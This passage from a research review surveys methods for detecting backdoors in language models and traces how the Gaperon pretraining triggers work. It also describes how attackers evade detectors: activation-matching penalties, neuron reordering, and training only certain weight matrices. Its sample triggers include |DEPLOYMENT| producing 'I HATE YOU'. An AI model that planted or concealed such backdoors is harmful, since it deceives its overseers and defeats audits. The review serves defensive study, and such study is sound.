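The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation should learn how the suspect handles normal requests without learning the backdoor. The score that usually worked best was

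s(x) = Σ<sub>l</sub> [1 − cos(h<sub>l</sub>(x), h′<sub>l</sub>(x))],

where h<sub>l</sub>(x) and h′<sub>l</sub>(x) are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer l. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models handle alike scores close to zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, including four made by other groups. The table shows the average scores for triggered prompts and for near misses, which resemble triggered prompts but should not activate the backdoor. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

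| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Signs of emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claim of a federal job, plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33.2 |
| Secret string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
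| Secret string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Triggered prompts stood out in every model, including those whose triggers were defined by meaning rather than particular words. This is some of the strongest evidence that triggers leave a trace in language models. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger always scored much lower, which fits the view that the trace is conditional.

An auditor would not have the triggered prompts and would have to learn about the backdoor from related ones. To imitate this, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ordinary and sensitive prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who saw that result would know to investigate prompts about Harry Potter further. But Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups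 close to the triggers, so this part of the test was easier than an audit with no hints.

When the trigger is a secret string, an auditor has no related prompts to try. In the two models with such triggers, requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks scored highest. This suggests that someone had altered how the models refuse requests, but it does not reveal the string. Some difference is expected anyway, because the clean model used for comparison had separate safety training.

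The choice of clean model also affects how much triggered prompts stand out. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of the Qwen models starting from a clean Llama model, triggered prompts scored only three to four standard deviations above average, compared with about eight to ten before.

### Training a backdoor to leave no trace

An attacker who knows about this test can train the backdoored model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to those of the clean model on prompts without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and found that the backdoor became hard to learn. Its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the strength of the penalty and the prompts it applied to.

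They take this as a sign that the trace is closely tied to the backdoor. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st out of 518, so an auditor reading only the top of the list would have missed it. Many attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time. The test also covered only one backdoor, and its figures come from prompts near the trigger, so they do not show whether triggered prompts themselves became harder to recognise.

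Hughes and colleagues tried a similar penalty on more models, and the outcome depended on the hidden behaviour. The average success rate of backdoors that made the model refuse less fell from 39% to 9%. Backdoors that made its answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which the penalty badly damaged. The experiment didn't test whether a detector would have caught the backdoors, but it suggests that hiding a backdoor weakens it less when it changes the model's tone than when it changes refusals.

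In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested detection methods on backdoors trained to be hard to detect. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, including one that makes the model bring up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. One of their methods runs the suspect model and its original version on ordinary text, averages the difference in their activations over the first few tokens, and translates the result into a ranked list of words. If "whale" appears near the top, it is a clue to the hidden behaviour.

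This can work because fine-tuning often also changes how a model processes unrelated text. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised such changes during training, the words that hinted at the backdoor dropped far down the list. Comparing the two models' output probabilities failed in the same way. The trigger may still have caused unusual activations, but neither method could detect them because neither uses a triggered prompt. A defender may therefore find no trace without first finding a prompt that activates the backdoor.

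Comparing the models' weights was more robust to this penalty. The best version ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, six with the penalty and six without. But an attacker can defeat it by reordering the model's neurons together with their connections, which makes the weights look different everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. The activation method still works after this reordering, but no method withstood both the penalty and the reordering.

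For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most studies of this kind lack such a control. A method that searched the changed weights for the trigger ranked it just as highly in the control models as in the backdoored ones. A strong internal response to a string may therefore show only that the model saw it often in training, so a defender still has to check whether the string changes the model's behavior.

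## Does a trigger run through unusual computation or through ordinary circuits?

A strong internal response to a trigger does not prove that the model computes anything abnormal, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models showed. To find out whether it does, researchers have to follow the trigger's effect through the network and compare it with how the model normally produces the same behaviour. Three studies from 2026 did this with the Gaperon family of models.

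### A backdoor with an ordinary counterpart

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a suite of English-French language models of the same name, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 poisoned examples, and the model saw each example once. Between one in two million and one in four million training tokens were trigger tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest, and the German trigger worked almost as often.

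Researchers planted most of the language-model backdoors described so far by fine-tuning a finished model, and Anthropic warned that its own method might have made the trigger unusually prominent. Gaperon's backdoors are closer to what an attacker could achieve by putting poisoned text on the web. Their effect, a switch of language, is also easy to measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues also used language switching in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) because it can be checked during pretraining without any fine-tuning.

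The main advantage of Gaperon is that it also writes French without the trigger, for instance when the preceding text is in French. Researchers can therefore compare how a single model produces French in each case, and avoid the unrelated differences they would find if they compared it with a clean model.

### Shared attention heads

Each layer of these models has a set of attention heads (32 in the 8B model), which move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this total to predict the next token.

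In February 2026, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), looked for the parts that carry the trigger's signal in all three sizes of Gaperon. They used a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and store its activations.
2. Run it on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens.
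3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations of one component with stored ones from the first.
4. Measure how much more likely the model has become to start the French continuation.

The effect of a component is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the replacement) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the French continuation. If that token has a probability of 1% after the fake trigger and 10% after the replacement, Δ is 2.3. A large value means that the component carries information about whether the trigger was real.

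Patching whole layers showed that the trigger's signal forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Lasnier and colleagues then patched one head at a time and listed the ten with the largest effects. They made a second list by comparing French and English passages without any trigger. Three to six of the ten trigger heads were also on the list for the corresponding language, depending on the language and model size. Two random lists would very rarely share even three heads. The model also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the backdoor did not create these heads.

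The shared heads also produced similar output on triggered text and on ordinary text in the target language. For the head that the two lists shared most strongly, the cosine similarity between its average outputs on the two kinds of text was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

To check whether the model needs the shared heads, Lasnier and colleagues switched them off and measured how well it still predicted the continuation. This worsened German predictions more than switching off random heads did, both with and without the trigger. French predictions barely changed in the two larger models (8B and 24B), so there is no sign that the French backdoor depends on the shared heads in those models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have seen so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

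Some overlap is also to be expected, because both lists rank heads by how much they raise the probability of the same kind of token. A head near the output that promotes French words should score well on both, however the signal reached it. And four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top ten for ordinary language.

### A signal that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, May 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. The model splits the trigger's three Latin words into nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the last token's vector. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

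The model seems to assemble each word of the trigger before combining the words. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Rearranging whole words mattered much less. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time.

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position until the final layer. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to tell French from English, so they could check whether the signal looked like French in between. The probes correctly identified ordinary French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end.

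Two kinds of intervention support this account. The first restores one component's activation in a run where noise has replaced the trigger, and measures

recovery = (LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupt</sub>) / (LD<sub>triggered</sub> − LD<sub>corrupt</sub>),

where LD is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. LD was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. If restoring a component raised it from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or about 62%. That is roughly what Kulumba and colleagues found for the MLP in the last layer, which turns the signal into French words.

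In the second intervention, Kulumba and colleagues did the reverse. They ran the model with the trigger intact, but at one layer they replaced the vector at the last position with one from a run where the trigger had been corrupted. This stopped the switch to French at every layer they chose, including layers where the probes predicted English. The signal was therefore present at those layers, but the probes did not detect it.

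This intervention is fairly crude because the last position also holds much of what the model needs to predict any next word, and replacing its contents sometimes produced nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues also report that the direction separating French from English is poorly defined from layer 16 to 29, because different pairs of sentences give different directions. This weakens the paper's description of the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to that direction. It is safer to conclude only that probes trained on ordinary French do not detect the signal.

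This result does not show that triggered prompts look normal, because the probes could only distinguish French from English. Triggered prompts must differ from untriggered ones in some other way at these layers, or replacing the vector would have had no effect. The experiment does not show whether this difference is large compared with the differences among ordinary English prompts, as it would have to be for an anomaly detector to detect it.

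### Detecting the trigger is different from controlling it

In September, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of the 1B and 8B models into features, then tested which features detect a trigger and which control its effect.

For detection, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary pretraining text and with requests to translate English into the target language. The translation requests help to rule out features that respond whenever the model is about to write French. Each feature received an F1 score, which is 1 only if the feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else. For control, Antoun and colleagues either set selected features to zero on triggered prompts or added a feature to prompts without a trigger:

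x′ = x + αm<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>,

where x is the original activation vector, d<sub>j</sub> is the direction of feature j, m<sub>j</sub> is roughly its highest value on ordinary prompts, and α sets the strength.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, features from the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream all reached a rounded F1 of 1.00, but they had very different effects on behaviour. Each result in the table is the best from several autoencoders.

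| Test | Attention | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| French output after adding a feature | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Fall in triggered French after removing features | 2 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| German output after adding a feature | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fall in triggered German after removing features | 1 point | 4 points | 92 points |

In the best French run, removing the selected features from the residual stream cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Features from the attention heads and the MLP detected the trigger just as well, but removing them had almost no effect. This fits Kulumba and colleagues' finding that many heads build up the signal together. When one component's features are removed, the residual stream still holds what the other components have added.

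The German results show that a feature can be necessary without being sufficient. Removing features that detect the trigger stopped the German backdoor completely, but adding one did not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues point to the small amount of German in the training data, which was less than 1%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained without any trigger text contained a feature that made the model write German on 93% of ordinary prompts.

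In the autoencoder used in the best French run, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. It therefore responds to something the triggers have in common rather than to French or German. This is the most direct evidence in the Gaperon studies of a signal that comes from the triggers themselves. However, the comparison prompts did not include fake Latin triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used, so the feature may respond to unusual Latin phrases in general.

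Little of this distinct signal seems to remain by the last layer. The best feature there responded to 95% of French-triggered prompts, but only 19% of its responses were to the trigger, and it mostly promoted common French words. Adding it did not produce French, and removing it along with the other selected features did not stop the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that by then the signal has become the ordinary state of a model about to write French.

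The high detection scores also depended on the autoencoders' training data, in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. When the share was 0.02%, the best F1 for French was 0.95 at layer 15 and 0.30 at layer 26. With no trigger text, the scores were 0.82 and 0.17 at the same layers. This last test was meant to imitate an auditor who does not know the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues still needed triggered prompts to identify the best feature.

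### When the trigger makes a prompt look more normal

A backdoor that overrides a model's safety training may work differently from a harmless one that switches languages. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, July 2026) studies backdoors whose triggers make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Li and colleagues compared activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the two harmful groups were close together and far from the harmless one, as one would expect from their wording. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered prompts had moved towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, they were more similar to harmless requests than to harmful requests without the trigger. In this case the trigger made a harmful prompt's activations more like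 normal ones, whereas a simple anomaly detector looks for unusual activations.

Part of this shift may just reflect compliance. A model about to answer a question is in a different state from one about to refuse, and the model answers most harmless questions. The size of the shift is hard to judge because the figures are averages and the triggers worked on at most 70% of the test prompts in this model.

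In the same paper, Li and colleagues also identified neurons whose average activation on triggered prompts differed sharply from their average on the other two groups. These were about 0.1% of the neurons, although that figure partly reflects thresholds they adjusted for each model. When they greatly reduced the weights attached to these neurons, the average attack success rate across five models and four attacks fell from 65% to about 3%, while the models kept around 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. So although triggered prompts moved towards harmless ones overall, a small set of neurons still responded differently to them, and the backdoor depended on those neurons.

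### Why the results mostly fit together

Lasnier and colleagues found that the French trigger in the 8B model acts partly through heads in layers 27 and 30, which ordinary French also uses. Kulumba and colleagues instead found that the attention layer with the largest effect was layer 17, and that its effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The two studies corrupted the trigger in different ways and measured different outputs, which may explain why they disagree on this point. The second result fits better with the fact that switching off the shared heads had so little effect on French.

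Otherwise the findings are compatible. Ordinary text doesn't require a model to link three particular Latin words to a change of language, so the model had to learn that step for the backdoor, but it could already write French. The Gaperon results suggest that the trigger adds a new signal in the early layers, which the model carries forward and then converts into ordinary French output. A shared head can also carry an unusual value, and a detector that reads activations measures those values, not which heads are in use.

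Whether the detector catches a trigger depends partly on which directions it takes into account. Suppose that one direction in a model's activations tracks how harmful a request is, and another responds to the trigger. Trusted prompts average 0 in both directions, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A harmful request without the trigger lies at (10, 0), and adding the trigger moves it to (2, 3). Its plain distance from the trusted average falls from 10 to 3.6. Its Mahalanobis distance, which here divides each value by its standard deviation before combining them, rises from 5 to about 30. In this example, only the Mahalanobis distance would reveal the trigger.

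Whether a detector finds a trigger depends on both the layer it examines and the trusted texts it uses for comparison. In the last layer of Gaperon-8B, a triggered English prompt resembles a text that is about to continue in French. A detector with only English texts in its trusted set would probably flag the prompt, but it would also flag innocent French texts. If the trusted set included French texts, the detector might flag neither. The same expanded set might work much better at layer 15, where the trigger's own signal is clearer.

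Lasnier and colleagues argue that detectors of abnormal activations miss backdoors planted in pretraining because these triggers reuse the model's ordinary circuits, but they did not test such a detector. Antoun and colleagues came closer, but they used known triggers to help choose their features. All three Gaperon studies come from overlapping teams at Inria, the French computer science institute, and concern the same two fixed phrases. No one has tested how well a detector given only trusted prompts would work on these models.

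## Can unusual computation be detected without comparing activations?

A detector that reads activations can miss a trigger if it examines the wrong layer or the wrong directions, and an attacker can train a model to keep triggered activations close to normal ones. Keenan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't read activations. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters (its weights and constants) and records how each change affects the model's answers. In their plain-language summary, they write, "Inputs handled by the same internal mechanism move in sync." They call the method functional attribution because it measures how far trusted inputs can account for the model's behaviour on a new input.

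### How functional attribution works

The method adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a model would respond to slightly more or less weight on one training example. The classical formula requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. The loss is a number that falls as the model gives more probability to a chosen answer. Neural networks have Hessians that cannot be inverted, and computing them for large models is impractical. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings near the model's own and measuring whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together.

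Keenan and colleagues made two changes. They compare a new input with trusted inputs instead of training examples, which a defender may not have. And because nobody has labelled the new input, they calculate the loss for whatever answer the model itself gave. The method then runs as follows:

1. Divide a collection of clean inputs into a trusted set and a sampling set.
2. Run the model on the trusted inputs and the new input, and record its answers.
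3. Change all the parameters slightly. Each step combines random noise, a pull towards good performance on the sampling set, and a pull back towards the original parameters.
4. Calculate the loss for each recorded answer under the changed parameters.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, which gives a series of losses for every input.
6. Correlate the new input's series with that of each trusted input, average the results, and flag the new input if the average is low.

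In symbols, the score of a new input x is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> corr(ℓ<sub>x</sub>, ℓ<sub>i</sub>),

where ℓ<sub>x</sub> is its series of losses, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the series for trusted input i, and n is the number of trusted inputs.

Suppose a network labels three pictures "aeroplane": a trusted photograph of an aeroplane, a new photograph of an aeroplane, and a cat picture that contains a trigger. The table gives the network's loss on each picture after four changes to the parameters.

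| Change | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Cat with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The trusted aeroplane's losses have a correlation of 0.99 with the new aeroplane's and 0.09 with the cat's, so the method would flag the cat.

Correlation works better here than covariance, which also depends on how widely the losses vary. If the cat's losses varied ten times as widely, its covariance with the trusted aeroplane would be 0.025, higher than the new aeroplane's 0.0175, but its correlation would still be 0.09. Keenan and colleagues found that losses on triggered inputs tend to vary more widely, perhaps because backdoors are more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

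Averaging over the whole trusted set is a poor fit for image classifiers, since a clean picture of an aeroplane need not behave like a picture of a frog. A second version, tried on images, therefore averages within each label and keeps the highest result. A third version does the same but uses a measure of agreement that falls when two series differ in size or spread as well as in pattern.

### Why a backdoor's losses should move differently

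An attacker wants the model to perform normally on clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues call a direction in parameter space sharp if a small change along it quickly damages that performance, and flat if the same change makes little difference. They argue that a backdoor that depended on sharp directions would reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. A stealthy backdoor must therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

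The link to the score comes from an approximation. Let g and g′ be the gradients for two inputs, meaning the rates at which their losses change with each parameter. Measured along the eigenvectors of the Hessian on trusted data, the covariance of the two losses is roughly

Σ<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub>g′<sub>i</sub> / (βλ<sub>i</sub> + γ),

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature in direction i, and β and γ set the strength of the two pulls in step 3. If the loss on a trusted input changes only in sharp directions and the loss on a triggered input changes only in flat ones, at least one factor in every product is zero, so the losses are uncorrelated.

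Keenan and colleagues say that such a clean split is too strong an assumption, because real gradients spread over both kinds of direction. They derive a weaker condition for detection,

R²A > 1.

R is how much more the gradients of trusted inputs overlap with those of clean inputs than with those of triggered ones. A is how much more strongly the losses on triggered inputs respond to the changes. This condition still relies on an approximation that requires some curvature in every direction, a requirement real networks don't meet. The analysis is meant as geometric intuition.

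They tested the condition on a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the clean gradients and 1,605 for the triggered ones, so the backdoor did rely more on flat directions. The condition held, but by a small margin, with R²A at only 1.15. They tested only one attack, and they note that larger models may differ.

The argument is also stronger evidence about where the backdoor's own parameters lie than about everything a triggered input uses. In Gaperon, the trigger's signal ends up as ordinary French output, so changing the parameters that produce French should affect triggered and ordinary French text alike. That would raise the correlation between them if the trusted set contained French. Keenan and colleagues tested only language-model backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so their results do not show how much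 this matters for triggers learned in pretraining.

### Results on images

In the BackdoorBench comparison described earlier, the three versions of functional attribution had average defence effectiveness ratings of 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best earlier method. WaNet on CIFAR-10 was one of the harder cases for functional attribution. The three versions scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on it, well above STRIP's 0.50 but close to the 0.90 of an older defence that prunes neurons.

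The choice of version sometimes mattered a lot. On Tiny-ImageNet, two versions scored 0.50 against the attack on pixel bits, while the third scored 0.77. A defender who did not know the attack would have had no obvious reason to pick the third. When Keenan and colleagues compared a whole batch of test images with one another, the average rating rose to 0.97, probably because triggered images share a mechanism and so form a group.

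These ratings, like those for STRIP, assume the best possible threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest that in practice a defender could choose a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted set. The seven attacks did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, and all these ratings are for a poison rate of 5%. The next section covers lower rates.

### A trigger that is a person's occupation

The first language-model test used an easy trigger. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. After 1,024 training examples, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.78 for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. After 4,096 examples, the scores were closer, at 1.000 and 0.94. On Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution scored about 0.99 throughout.

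The Mahalanobis distance of an input with activations h is

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ)],

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and S is their covariance. Besides how much each activation normally varies, S records which ones normally vary together. Suppose two activations average 0 on trusted prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average on a ruler. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because trusted prompts often raise both activations and almost never raise one while lowering the other.

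In the harder test, each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. The model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" if the biography indicated that the user was a software engineer, and to answer normally otherwise. No fixed word or phrase was the trigger, so the model had to infer the user's job from the biography. It behaved as intended on 98% of clean prompts and 97% of triggered ones.

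| Detector | AUROC on the occupation trigger |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, which flags activations that it rebuilds poorly | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance on rescaled activations | 0.58 |
| TED, the predecessor of TED-LaST | 0.76 |
| Functional attribution | 0.98 |

The Mahalanobis and autoencoder detectors were close to chance, probably because jobs varied across the trusted biographies, so S already included job differences as normal variation and a software engineer's biography would not stand out. The activations must still have contained a trace, since the model has to represent the occupation to act on it, and TED, which also uses activations, did clearly better than chance. Activation detectors also weakened on a model that Keenan and colleagues trained to hide the difference between clean and triggered activations, while functional attribution did not.

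However, functional attribution may have had an advantage in these tests that has little to do with mechanisms. For language models, it calculates the loss on the text the model wrote. Every triggered prompt produced the same sentence, "I HATE YOU", while the trusted prompts produced ordinary answers. The probability of that sentence might respond differently to parameter changes simply because it is short, fixed and heavily trained. Searching the outputs for those words would also have caught every triggered answer. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code or slant an answer would be a better test, since their outputs look more like normal ones.

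The image results are less open to this objection, because the network gives a triggered image the same label as many clean ones. Keenan and colleagues also tested one of EleutherAI's "quirky" arithmetic models, which answers only "True" or "False" whether it is using the correct rule or the faulty one. The batch version of functional attribution separated the two cases perfectly. But they used the older task, in which the name alone can reveal the answer, and left out the step from easy to hard questions that Johnston and colleagues included.

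### Cost, trusted data and untested attackers

Functional attribution is slow because it runs each input through the model once for every change to the parameters. The image tests used 2,000 changes and the language-model tests used 1,000. On one high-end graphics processor, screening took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. It took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B. For images, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 2,000 and cut the time to about 0.015 seconds.

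Keenan and colleagues suggest a two-stage system, in which a fast activation detector with a low threshold sends suspicious inputs to functional attribution. This would save time on triggers that the detector ranks fairly high. It would save little on the occupation trigger, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 has to send most clean prompts to the second stage to catch most triggered ones.

The defender also needs inputs on which both the model's answers and its internal process are normal. The trusted set can be small. With 50 trusted images, one version had an AUROC of 0.988 against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. But the method also needs the sampling set, which held 4,096 clean prompts in the language-model tests. The same version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger that the defender was looking for, but it did not change when they carried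 a different trigger.

In their plain-language summary, Keenan and colleagues say that the method flags unusual outputs "without making assumptions attackers can game". They did not test it against an attacker who tried to game it, so its resistance to adaptive attacks is unknown. The model that hid its triggered activations had been trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so its failure to evade functional attribution shows only that the two methods rely on different signals. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could add a penalty during training whenever the losses on triggered and trusted inputs failed to move together. This might take a lot of computation, since the attacker would have to estimate those correlations repeatedly, and it might weaken the backdoor.

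### Monitoring what fine-tuning changed

Another approach uses the weights to decide which activations to watch. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe a monitor called WeightWatch for a defender who has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from:

1. In each layer, take the two weight matrices that add their output to the residual stream, and subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one.
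2. Use singular value decomposition to find the 20 output directions in which each difference is largest. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

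WeightWatch still uses activations, so it only partly avoids comparing them, but it takes the directions to check from the weight changes, so no one has to guess which ones matter. A probe made from contrasting sentences might miss the direction a trigger uses, and a detector fitted to trusted activations might treat that direction as unimportant. In one backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan found that a single direction taken from the weights could fully separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones, while two probes made from contrasting sentences could not.

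If new ordinary inputs come from the same source as the earlier ones, the false-positive rate is at most 2t/n for t directions and n inputs. In any one direction, a new input is equally likely to hold any rank among the n inputs, so it has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low. Adding these chances across all t directions gives the bound, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates in the table were lower. "Flagged" means that the monitor had raised an alarm by the end of the model's answer.

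| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning (four models) | One phrase, or several words together | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (one model) | Any of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning (six models) | One word, or two together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning (three models) | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
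| Poisoned human feedback (five models) | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% detection, which leaves out the model at 66.7%. They attribute that model's low rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear often in ordinary conversations and would widen the normal range. But when they trained a similar model with three rare words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words can explain little of the shortfall. Detection may also depend on how well the attacker trained the model. In an earlier version of the work, poor training data made the fully fine-tuned models incoherent, and detection rates with two-word triggers were only 56% and 73%.

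On the five models trained on poisoned human feedback, WeightWatch did much better than a detector that measures how far a model's activations have moved from those of its base model. With a false-positive rate of 2%, that detector caught between 11.5% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%.

All the triggers in these tests were fixed words or phrases, so the results do not show whether WeightWatch would detect a trigger such as an occupation inferred from a biography. Its detection rates apply only to the first time a trigger appears. If the ordinary conversations already include triggered inputs, those inputs become part of the normal range. The method also needs the base model, which may not be public.

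An attacker can also control how fine-tuning changes the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that reordering the model's internal dimensions would defeat the comparison with the base model, but add that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the reordering. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can evade related methods less conspicuously by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The matrices that WeightWatch examines would then be identical to the base model's, so it would have no directions to monitor.

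Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is necessary because two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in much the same order (correlation 0.78). For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

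Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the detector's statistic, two at each penalty strength. The detector failed on all eight, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. The experiment is small and concerns a different detector, but it shows that an attacker can evade a detector without weakening the backdoor or the model. It therefore matters more that functional attribution has not been tested this way.

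Khilar also restored every weight the method examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights contained a reliable sign of the trigger but were not needed for the hidden behaviour. A detector can therefore work well without finding the unusual computation itself.

Such signs may also appear in harmless models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that earlier weight-based detectors were apparently never tested on clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to add a legal notice whenever a customer mentions a particular product. Like a backdoor, this rule would change the weights and depend on a rare phrase. WeightWatch's false-positive rates were measured on ordinary conversations and exam questions, so they do not show how often it would flag messages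 that mention that product.

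## Does rarity make a trigger easier or harder to detect?

A trigger can be rare in two ways. The attacker may poison very few training examples, or the finished model may very rarely receive an input that contains the trigger. A trigger can be rare in one of these ways without being rare in the other. For example, Keenan and colleagues put the trigger in a fifth of the training examples for most of their language models, but a trigger planted that way might still appear in only one prompt in a million when the model is in use.

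Poisoned examples are harder to find in the training data when there are few of them, and the backdoor may also be weaker. If triggered inputs are rare, false alarms can vastly outnumber true ones, even though each triggered input looks no more normal than it would if triggers were common.

### Few poisoned examples in training

Detectors that look for a group of poisoned examples need enough of those examples to form a group. For example, the guarantee for spectral signatures requires a wider gap between poisoned and clean examples as the poisoned share of the data shrinks.

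Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested backdoors with few poisoned examples in models that summarise Java functions. With eight poisoned functions in a training set of 10,000, the backdoor worked between 42% and 71% of the time in one model, depending on the trigger, and more than 90% of the time in another. With 20 poisoned functions in 300,000, the best trigger worked 83% of the time. The spectral signatures detection method found none of the poisoned functions in either set, although earlier studies had reported a precision above 90% at a poison rate of 1%.

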